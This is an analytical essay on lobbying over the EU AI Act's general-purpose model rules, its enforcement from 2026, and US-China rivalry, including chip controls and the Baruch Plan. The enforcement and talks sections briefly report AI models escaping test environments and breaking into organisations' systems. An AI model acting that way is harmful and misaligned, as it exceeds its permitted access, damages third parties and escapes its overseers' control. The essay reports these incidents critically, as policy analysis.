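The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Legislators agreed on these duties in December 2023 but left much of the detail for officials, experts and companies to settle later. Opponents who had failed to keep the duties out of the law could therefore still try to shape them, in technical meetings that few voters followed.

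### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and sorted AI systems by their use. Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that a system that screens job applicants, for example, would face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. But one general-purpose model can do both jobs and thousands of others. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that such a model is hard to place in any of the Act's risk categories because it has no particular purpose.

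The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, warned about this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Uuk works there and helped shape the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so he has a reason to present them as a success. Gstrein and his co-authors write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators. Both accounts can be right, since legislators knew about the gap but had not expected it to matter so soon.

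Slovenia, which chaired the Council of member-state governments in late 2021, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately, and France developed the idea as chair in 2022. In December 2022 the Council agreed that some duties for high-risk uses should extend to general-purpose systems, but only once a later Commission act had set out how they would apply, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2022).

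The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for direct duties on developers of "foundation models", then a common name for large general-purpose models. Its negotiators wanted developers to find and reduce a model's risks early, whatever product it ended up in, and to give businesses building on the model enough documentation to understand it.

### Three governments object

The Commission, the Council and the Parliament settle the final text of EU laws in closed negotiations called trilogues. At a meeting in November 2023, France and Germany asked to remove the rules on foundation models from the Act, and the Parliament's team ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, told IAPP that on that day he would have given the whole Act at most a 10 per cent chance of passing.

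Italy then joined France and Germany in a paper, described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which explain how a model works and what its limits are, and a European body could check them. There would be no penalties at first, but governments could add some later if companies broke the code. A blocking minority needs at least four states, so these three could not formally block an EU law alone, but they had nearly half the EU's population.

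Their stated reason was that the risks of AI lie in its uses, not in the technology. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, also gave an economic reason, saying that Europe had to regulate only applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral AI had started in Paris that April, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had money from SAP and Bosch, two of the country's largest companies (Fortune, 2023). France had promoted separate rules for general-purpose AI a year earlier, before Mistral existed.

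### Mistral's case and its access to governments

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, put the argument most clearly in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He argued that people can write malware in the programming language C, but governments ban malware and strengthen networks instead of regulating C. He saw foundation models as a more abstract way of programming computers, and nothing in their behaviour that called for different treatment.

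The California Chamber of Commerce later made the same objection to SB 1047. It is a strong objection because the harm a model does depends heavily on who uses it and for what, and a hospital or bank knows its own setting far better than the model's developer can. Mistral, which then had 22 employees, also worried about fixed compliance costs, as small companies usually do.

The comparison with C is less convincing, because a programming language does not give its user knowledge or write the program. A developer can also test a model once, before thousands of businesses build on it. If the law covers only applications, each of those businesses has to answer for faults in a model that it did not train and often cannot inspect. Regulating only applications would therefore have moved some of the cost from Mistral to its customers, many of them also small companies.

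An article on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, estimated that compliance would add roughly 1 per cent to the cost of developing a model below the level of GPT-4. This weakens the claim that the rules would put European start-ups out of business, though the estimate cannot include the cost of legal uncertainty while nobody yet knows what a duty requires.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, collected much of the evidence on companies' access to policymakers. Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after it was founded. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister and had said in 2022 that "we need more regulation". Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, attended a dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder later wrote that he had said something one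 week and the state had made an announcement based on it the next.

In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its lobbying papers argued for regulating AI applications but not the models themselves, and the government later argued for the same approach.

These facts show that very young companies had unusual access to governments. They are weaker evidence that the companies changed the governments' minds, because ministers had their own reasons. In April 2023, before most of the meetings, an internal memo in Germany's economy ministry had recommended that the ministry make itself visible on AI. Politicians who wanted a national AI success may have been as eager for contact as the start-ups were.

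Large American companies also lobbied. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reported that 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. Three months later, the group put the corporate share at 78 per cent. By either count, universities and civil society groups had far fewer of these meetings.

Mistral's argument about European independence became less convincing in February 2024, when Microsoft invested €15 million in the company and agreed to host its models. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The question was reasonable given the timing, but the timing does not prove that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf, and Mistral had its own interest in lighter rules.

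### The compromise

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a session of about 36 hours. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

| Type of general-purpose model | What its developer must do |
|---|---|
| Any model | Write technical documentation; inform businesses that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
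| Open-source model without systemic risk | Only the copyright policy and the training summary |
| Model with systemic risk, open or closed | All the duties for any model, plus risk assessment and reduction, evaluations that include adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

"Systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The Commission can also designate models that used less. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 had passed the threshold, so Mistral expected to face just the basic duties at first.

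The open-source exemption addressed part of the case for open weights by sparing small projects most of the paperwork. It does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

Both sides made important concessions. The Parliament lost several duties it had wanted for all foundation models, including checks on fundamental rights. The three governments had to accept binding duties, which they had opposed, along with fines. But the Act delayed the fines and left the detail to a code, much as their joint paper had proposed. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us". Under the coding procedure, this counts as the Act's promoters bargaining with Mistral through the French government.

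### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes this vagueness partly to how late legislators added general-purpose AI to the text. They left the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission's new AI Office would organise. The code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can show that they comply with the Act by following it, and the rest must show this another way.

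The drafting of the code involved nearly a thousand participants. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Corporate Europe Observatory had accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the code. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission opposing the code. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the code did not appear until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

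More than 20 companies signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the code's copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Kaplan's second complaint is partly a matter of interpretation, because a code that added nothing to such general duties would have been useless. But Meta had a problem that most signatories did not. It had trained its largest Llama model with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, too many for the open-source exemption, and the code would have required it to keep controlling the risks of a model that anyone could download and alter. Meta remained bound by the Act after refusing to sign, but it had to argue for its own reading of the law, which a company with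 many lawyers is able to do.

American pressure over the Act began before the Trump administration. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023) describes a "last-ditch push" on the Act by the US government under President Biden. Under President Trump, the objections became public threats. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That fine was imposed under a competition law, not the AI Act, but the Commission would have to expect a similar response if it fined an American AI developer.

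### A partial delay

In March 2025 Mensch said that the Act had been premature but was now "in a workable state", and that fragmented European markets were a bigger problem (Bertuzzi 2025). In early July, Mistral nevertheless joined the aircraft maker Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) adds that the Commission had said in June that it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed for compliance were not ready.

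The Commission did not pause the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. That November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU technology law. The package would delay the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on when technical standards were ready. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposal did not directly affect the Commission's coming powers over developers of general-purpose models.

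Governments and the Parliament agreed on fixed dates. Duties for most high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products in August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate images of child abuse, or sexually explicit material about people without their consent.

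A Council of the EU (2026) paper shows that in April 2026 the negotiators were still dividing responsibility between the AI Office and national authorities for products whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. By August the AI Office was enforcing the rules then in force for these products. A developer could therefore gain time on one part of the Act while facing a stronger central regulator on another.

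### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

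The first test came from two incidents that happened before the powers took effect. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. In the other, which Anthropic disclosed, a Claude model reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about OpenAI's incident from a company blog post.

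OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. However, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

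Any case may depend on an exemption for research. The Act mainly governs models and systems that companies put on the European market, and some lawyers argue that an accident during internal testing falls outside the Act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, because dangerous abilities will often appear first in testing. The gap comes from the Act's original design, which treated AI as a product whose risks begin when somebody sells or uses it. The summer's incidents are strong evidence that a model can't be left alone just because it has no commercial use, since the models did damage before anyone had used them commercially.

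### How the opponents' salience changed

The table codes three opponents as the Parliament's negotiators probably saw them in late 2023, and as the Commission probably saw them afterwards.

| Opponent | Late 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 | Main treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Definitive: power borrowed from France | Definitive: wanted a pause before August | Dominant: has signed the code and can live with it | Bargained with |
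| Meta | Dominant: money and lobbyists | Definitive: duties about to apply | Dominant: no public dispute with the AI Office | Heard and refused |
| US government | Dominant: an ally with some objections | Definitive: opposed the code before publication | Definitive: American companies face investigation | Heard and refused |

Mistral had little power of its own in 2023, and the Parliament could not have won its consent without negotiating with the French government. Meta's coding for 2023 is the least certain, because Mistral and three governments were already making many of the same arguments. Meta's claim probably became less urgent once its newest model was closed.

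The US government fits "definitive" better than "dangerous" because European officials continued to deal with it as an ally, though its conduct is less legitimate than its standing as a government. It could be classed as dangerous if those officials considered trade threats an improper way to influence their laws. The US position is also awkward because American officials had themselves forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June.

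### Complacency or unfinished work

One explanation for the changes after 2024 is that the Act's promoters relaxed after winning the vote. They had written fixed dates into the law before the standards existed, and then published the Code of Practice late. This gave companies a good argument for delay and more time to make it. On this view, the promoters underestimated opponents who would still have money, lawyers and friendly governments after the public stopped paying attention.

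The delays do not fit this explanation well. Mistral, Meta and the US government fought hardest over general-purpose models, yet those rules and the powers to enforce them took effect on schedule. The rules that were delayed concern high-risk uses, which France, Germany and Italy had called the right thing to regulate. Airbus and ASML also wanted a delay, so some opponents did benefit, but the most prominent opponents of 2023 did not get the delay they needed most, to the rules for general-purpose models.

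Lack of readiness explains the delay better. A company cannot easily show that its hiring software meets an unfinished standard. National regulators were also behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their main contact point for supervision, a step due by August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao 高, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Yicai. If the rules had taken effect on time, enforcement would have varied between countries, and some would probably have had none.

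But readiness depends partly on the opponents, because companies help to write the standards. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act relies on industry's own rule-making more than earlier EU product laws did. The Commission's first proposal would have let the deadline move with the standards, which gave companies a reason to work slowly. The fixed dates in the final package removed most of that incentive.

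Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager, who presented the Act in 2021, had both left the Commission by the end of 2024, and their successors put more weight on Europe's competitiveness. Some of the apparent concessions to the Act's opponents may have been the new Commission pursuing its own aims.

Staffing is the best evidence that the EU still underestimates the companies it regulates. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. SOMO, a Dutch group critical of large companies, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. The Commission has asked for 38 more enforcement staff, but getting them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

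## China and the United States as rival states

China and the United States are home to most of the companies that build frontier AI models, and each government sees the other as its main competitor. Either country can obstruct a safety measure directly, by staying out of an agreement that would not work without it. It can also do so indirectly, when opponents of a rule in the other country warn that the rule would let their rival win the AI race.

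| Rival | As an actor that stays out | As an argument at home |
|---|---|---|
| China, in American debates | A worldwide testing regime or slowdown needs its consent | "If we slow down, China wins" |
| United States, in Chinese debates | It stays outside the governance bodies that China promotes | American chip controls prove that China must rely on itself |

A promoter of AI safety rules needs to know whether it faces opposition from the Chinese government or an argument about China made by domestic opponents. Only the Chinese government can reverse its refusal to join a treaty, but a California senator can answer an argument about China by showing that a bill would not slow American companies down.

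In November 2026, President Trump made his acceptance of guardrails conditional on a lead over China, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On the Chinese side, Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), describes Washington as treating AI as a tool of national security. Chinese writers, however, seem to use American behaviour more to justify building their own chips than to oppose safety rules.

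### The competition argument

The argument against slowing American AI companies is strongest when it grants that AI is dangerous. Suppose that very capable AI gives whoever has it first a large military and economic advantage, and that Chinese developers are close behind. A rule that delayed American companies by six months would then only change who builds dangerous AI first, and the new leader would answer to a one-party state. The technical risk would be the same, but democratic governments would have less influence over how developers managed it. Someone very worried about catastrophe can accept this argument, because a developer needs a comfortable lead to stop and test.

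This depends on three factual premises: China is close, restraint at home slows the leader, and China would not restrain itself in return.

China's best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public American models. Zhou adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking, and that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. However, a single test can overstate a model's ability, and none of these comparisons includes the stronger systems that American companies have not released.

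Bessent thinks China's own chips, by contrast, are "probably many years behind". Both assessments can be right if Chinese companies make up for weaker chips by renting foreign computing power, writing more efficient software and training on the outputs of American models. To the extent that they copy American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it means a company three months behind would not necessarily take the lead three months after the leader stopped.

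The premise that restraint slows the leader is weak for disclosure laws, plausible for waiting periods, and true by definition for a pause. SB 53 has required American developers to publish safety plans since January 2026, and they still had the best models in December. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the whole public gap with China. The developer could do other work in the meantime, so the real delay would be shorter, but it would recur with each big improvement.

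Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a government safety assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Chinese companies have still narrowed the gap with the United States, which shows that a country can require approval before release and make fast progress. However, the rules mostly cover political and illegal content, so they are poor evidence of how much rules on catastrophic risk would slow progress.

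### Would the rival reciprocate?

The last premise matters most, because if both countries showed restraint, neither would fall behind. Game theorists would describe the choice in one of two ways, depending on what is at stake. The table ranks the outcomes for one country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | If dominance is the main stake | If losing control of AI is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
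| Both countries restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| It races while the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while the rival races | 1 | 1 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so promises are useless unless somebody can enforce them. The right-hand column is an assurance game, in which each country prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. Neither side then gains by cheating, so inspections and hotlines can be enough. Holding back alone is the worst result in both columns, which makes the competition argument a good one against strict limits that bind only one country. The argument is much weaker against mutual limits, and people who disagree about mutual limits often disagree about which game the two countries are in, not about how trustworthy China is.

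The table's rankings also depend on the loser of a race accepting defeat. "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Eric Schmidt (formerly of Google), Alexandr Wang (Scale AI) and Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), questions whether it would. According to Slashdot's summary, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, the paper warns that an American bid for exclusive control of superhuman AI could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack. If that is right, winning is also dangerous, and the ranking of 4 for racing alone is too high.

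### What China has done and said

China has more binding rules on AI than the US federal government, but they are scattered. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists the 2023 measures on generative AI services and a later requirement to label AI-generated content. It also lists a safety framework, now in its second version, that discusses loss of control but is not legally binding. On 3 November 2026 an official of the national planning agency said that China would speed up basic, comprehensive legislation on AI. Caixin's report, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), noted that the country still had no unified national AI law. The government had already put such a law on its legislative plan in 2023, so the announcement is weak evidence that one will pass soon.

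China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, and its aims include ensuring AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. The United States did not join.

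The two reports differ on how WAICO relates to the United Nations. China Economic Review describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. However, the founding agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the signing. He said the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's membership matters more for frontier safety than its legal form because, apart from China, none of the founders that these reports name has a leading frontier developer. WAICO could therefore help poorer countries get access to AI but could not limit the most capable models.

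On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), in which Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

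The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing gives more space to the divide between rich and poor countries, and blames unnamed countries for destroying trust between the great powers through export controls and exclusive "small circles". Qing recommends starting with non-sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health, then working up to harder ones. This is a sensible way to build trust over a decade, but it leaves frontier models until late. Qing also asks governments to leave industry room to experiment, and never proposes slowing AI development.

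Other Chinese statements express less alarm. In September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, China rejected what it saw as American "fearmongering". Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argued that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Zhou Zhou's *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (2026), published in a newsletter on Chinese technology, treated the American debate as a contest over who defines danger and writes the rules, which is close to David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. A slowdown that began today would also preserve the American lead, which gives Chinese officials another reason for suspicion.

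Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily has also published an interview about superintelligence, "Better slow than sorry", which was reprinted in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*. The interview includes the question of what would happen if a superintelligence turned out to be "super-malevolent". The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own, so the interview shows only that people in China can argue for caution in public.

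A November 2026 report may be closer to what Chinese experts would accept in practice. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) wrote *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributors from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and several Western institutions. They want tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and a way for countries to check one another's safety commitments. They found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Their proposals overlap a good deal with what Amodei and the sponsors of SB 53 asked for. However, the report is not government policy, and it leaves out military AI altogether.

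### China's military and industrial aims

China's government wants AI technology as well as safeguards. In a 2017 national plan, it set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xinhua reported that China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $175 billion, in 2025. President Xi Jinping called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

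Technical standards can make products safer and can also favour the companies whose methods they describe. Chinese bodies have led the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular industries such as manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

China's armed forces have had "intelligentised" warfare as a goal since at least 2019. Qing describes autonomous weapons and AI-assisted command as a danger but doesn't mention China's own. American forces are doing similar work, and Zhou cites foreign press reports that they used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. The prisoner's dilemma fits military AI best, because neither military is likely to give up a tool that it believes the other is using.

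Chinese companies are also pursuing the kind of progress that worries safety researchers most. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they may underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, and a government that listens to them would tend to see AI development as a race for dominance.

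So far, China has accepted rules that barely slow its AI development and has asked for international bodies in which it would have more influence. A government that would refuse real limits might act this way, but so might one that is waiting for an offer. The United States has never offered to restrain its own frontier developers in return for Chinese limits, so the premise that China will not reciprocate is untested.

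### Summits and talks

China and the United States both signed a declaration on frontier AI risks at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for AI that is inclusive, safe and trustworthy. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Because the statement contained no binding limits, the American refusal did little direct damage to safety, and China's signature is not much evidence that it would accept limits. But the refusal put the United States in the role that American politicians usually assign to China, and Chinese diplomats could easily point to the contrast.

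Talks between the two governments resumed in earnest in 2026. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement gave few details. Such a channel is still useful in an assurance game. American AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems that summer, and if an agent from one country breaks into the other's systems, officials need a quick way to explain that it was an accident.

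Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected strong regulation in his speech there, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

The only guardrail described concerns the military. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small engagement, and neither version defines what a human must do to count as involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding extends the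 2024 agreement beyond nuclear weapons, at least in words. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Chip export controls

Export controls are the main American alternative to racing. If China can't get enough advanced chips, the United States keeps its lead without having to hurry, and could in principle use some of that lead for safety work. The US government has repeatedly changed its policy on these controls.

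| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration stops sales of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| January 2025 | It issues a rule that would extend licensing to most of the world |
| April and May 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and drops the worldwide rule |
| July and August 2025 | It allows the H20 again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
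| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries |

The H200 decision drew strong criticism from former officials. UDLAP's *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision, rightly focusing on how soon powerful chips might produce superintelligence. If they will do so soon, strict controls make sense because a short delay could decide who gets it. If superintelligence is far off, controls mainly cost American companies sales and encourage China to build its own chips. The defence relied on a claim that AI progress had levelled off. Developments in 2026 have disproved that claim, so the paper's own reasoning now supports tighter controls.

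The November 2026 rule closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

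The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS, 2026). Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their regulations, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about chip restrictions. A foreign government trying to predict U.S. policy has to guess which department will prevail.

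The reversals weaken Washington's competition argument. An administration that believed a narrow Chinese lead would be disastrous would not sell China the H200 for a share of the revenue. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the chip, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own. This suggests that sales do not keep China dependent on American hardware, as supporters of the sales had hoped they would. It also suggests that each new restriction strengthens the case in Beijing for self-reliance, which is a problem for supporters of restrictions.

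Export controls and talks also work against each other. Qing cites unilateral controls as one reason cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment has stalled. This claim serves the Chinese government, which wants the chips, but it may also be true. Controls help in a race for dominance, but they make it harder to build the trust that an assurance game requires.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

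The United States has tried before to negotiate control of a dangerous new technology with its main rival. In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, a group under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, proposed a way to prevent a nuclear arms race. The group thought inspectors could never reliably police national atomic industries, because the same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. It therefore recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. If a government seized a plant, other countries would see it and have time to respond.

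Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch had added that violators would face swift punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, only after the system of control was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949.

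The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse. During the transition it would have had to open its territory to foreigners and give up its own research, while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to build them. The United States could count on a majority in the UN of 1946, so Soviet leaders would have seen an authority without a veto as an American one. Stalin had also expanded the Soviet bomb programme into a crash effort in August 1945.

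Historians disagree about whether better terms could have succeeded. Those who blame Baruch point to the veto clause, which Acheson also thought a mistake, and to the two atomic tests the United States carried out in the Pacific in July 1946, during the negotiations. They can also cite the Soviet government's 1947 offer of periodic inspections of declared plants as evidence that its position could move. Those who think no terms would have worked, including David Holloway in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argue that Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever Washington offered.

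The pessimists have the stronger argument about 1946. The United States would not disarm before inspections began, the Soviet Union would not accept intrusive inspections before the United States disarmed, and dropping the veto clause would have solved neither problem. But the two countries agreed to limit nuclear testing in 1963 and missiles in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had largely caught up, and each side could check much of the other's compliance by satellite or other remote monitoring.

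American planners understood Soviet objections, but many underrated Soviet power. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. Anyone who believed him could assume that failure at the UN would do little harm. American officials who think China is many years behind in chips risk a similar mistake, especially since Chinese models are only months behind.

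The comparison is more hopeful in one respect, because neither country has a monopoly on frontier AI, so neither would have to disarm while the other kept the only weapons. Verification could be harder than in 1946 because anyone can copy a model's weights onto a few disks, or easier because training a frontier model still takes very large numbers of chips in data centres that are difficult to hide. Governments could probably check promises about training more easily than promises about use, particularly military use.

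### Coding China's salience

The measure to code here is a mutual limit on frontier AI development, based on US policymakers' perceptions. The last date has two rows because the answer depends on the subject under discussion.

| Date and subject | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023, frontier risks in general | Yes: skilled engineers, a huge market | Yes: a guest at Bletchley, though under chip controls | No | Dominant |
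| Early 2025, frontier risks in general | Yes: DeepSeek near the frontier | No: Vice President Vance warned allies against authoritarian partners | No | Dormant |
| Late 2026, military AI | Yes: armed forces with their own AI | Yes: a party whose promise counts | Yes: fear of accidents | Definitive |
| Late 2026, chips and models | Yes: strong open models, its own chip industry | No: accusations of copying and cyberattacks | Yes: restrictions taking effect | Dangerous |

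China clearly had power throughout, and its urgency rose as AI incidents and American restrictions multiplied. Its stakeholder class changes with its legitimacy. Bessent expressed both of the late 2026 views in a single interview, praising an agreement with Xi on military AI and calling Chinese models dangerous. These views may be consistent, since he could regard China as a proper party to that agreement and its conduct elsewhere as improper.

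Legitimacy depends on shared norms, so it is harder to code between states than within one. When a company lobbies against a California bill, courts and election law settle most questions about whether its conduct is proper. Washington and Beijing have no comparable authority to decide whether chip controls are legitimate self-defence or an abuse of power, or whether training on a rival's outputs is theft. Qing treats American controls as improper, so a coder who took Beijing's point of view could easily class the United States as dangerous too.

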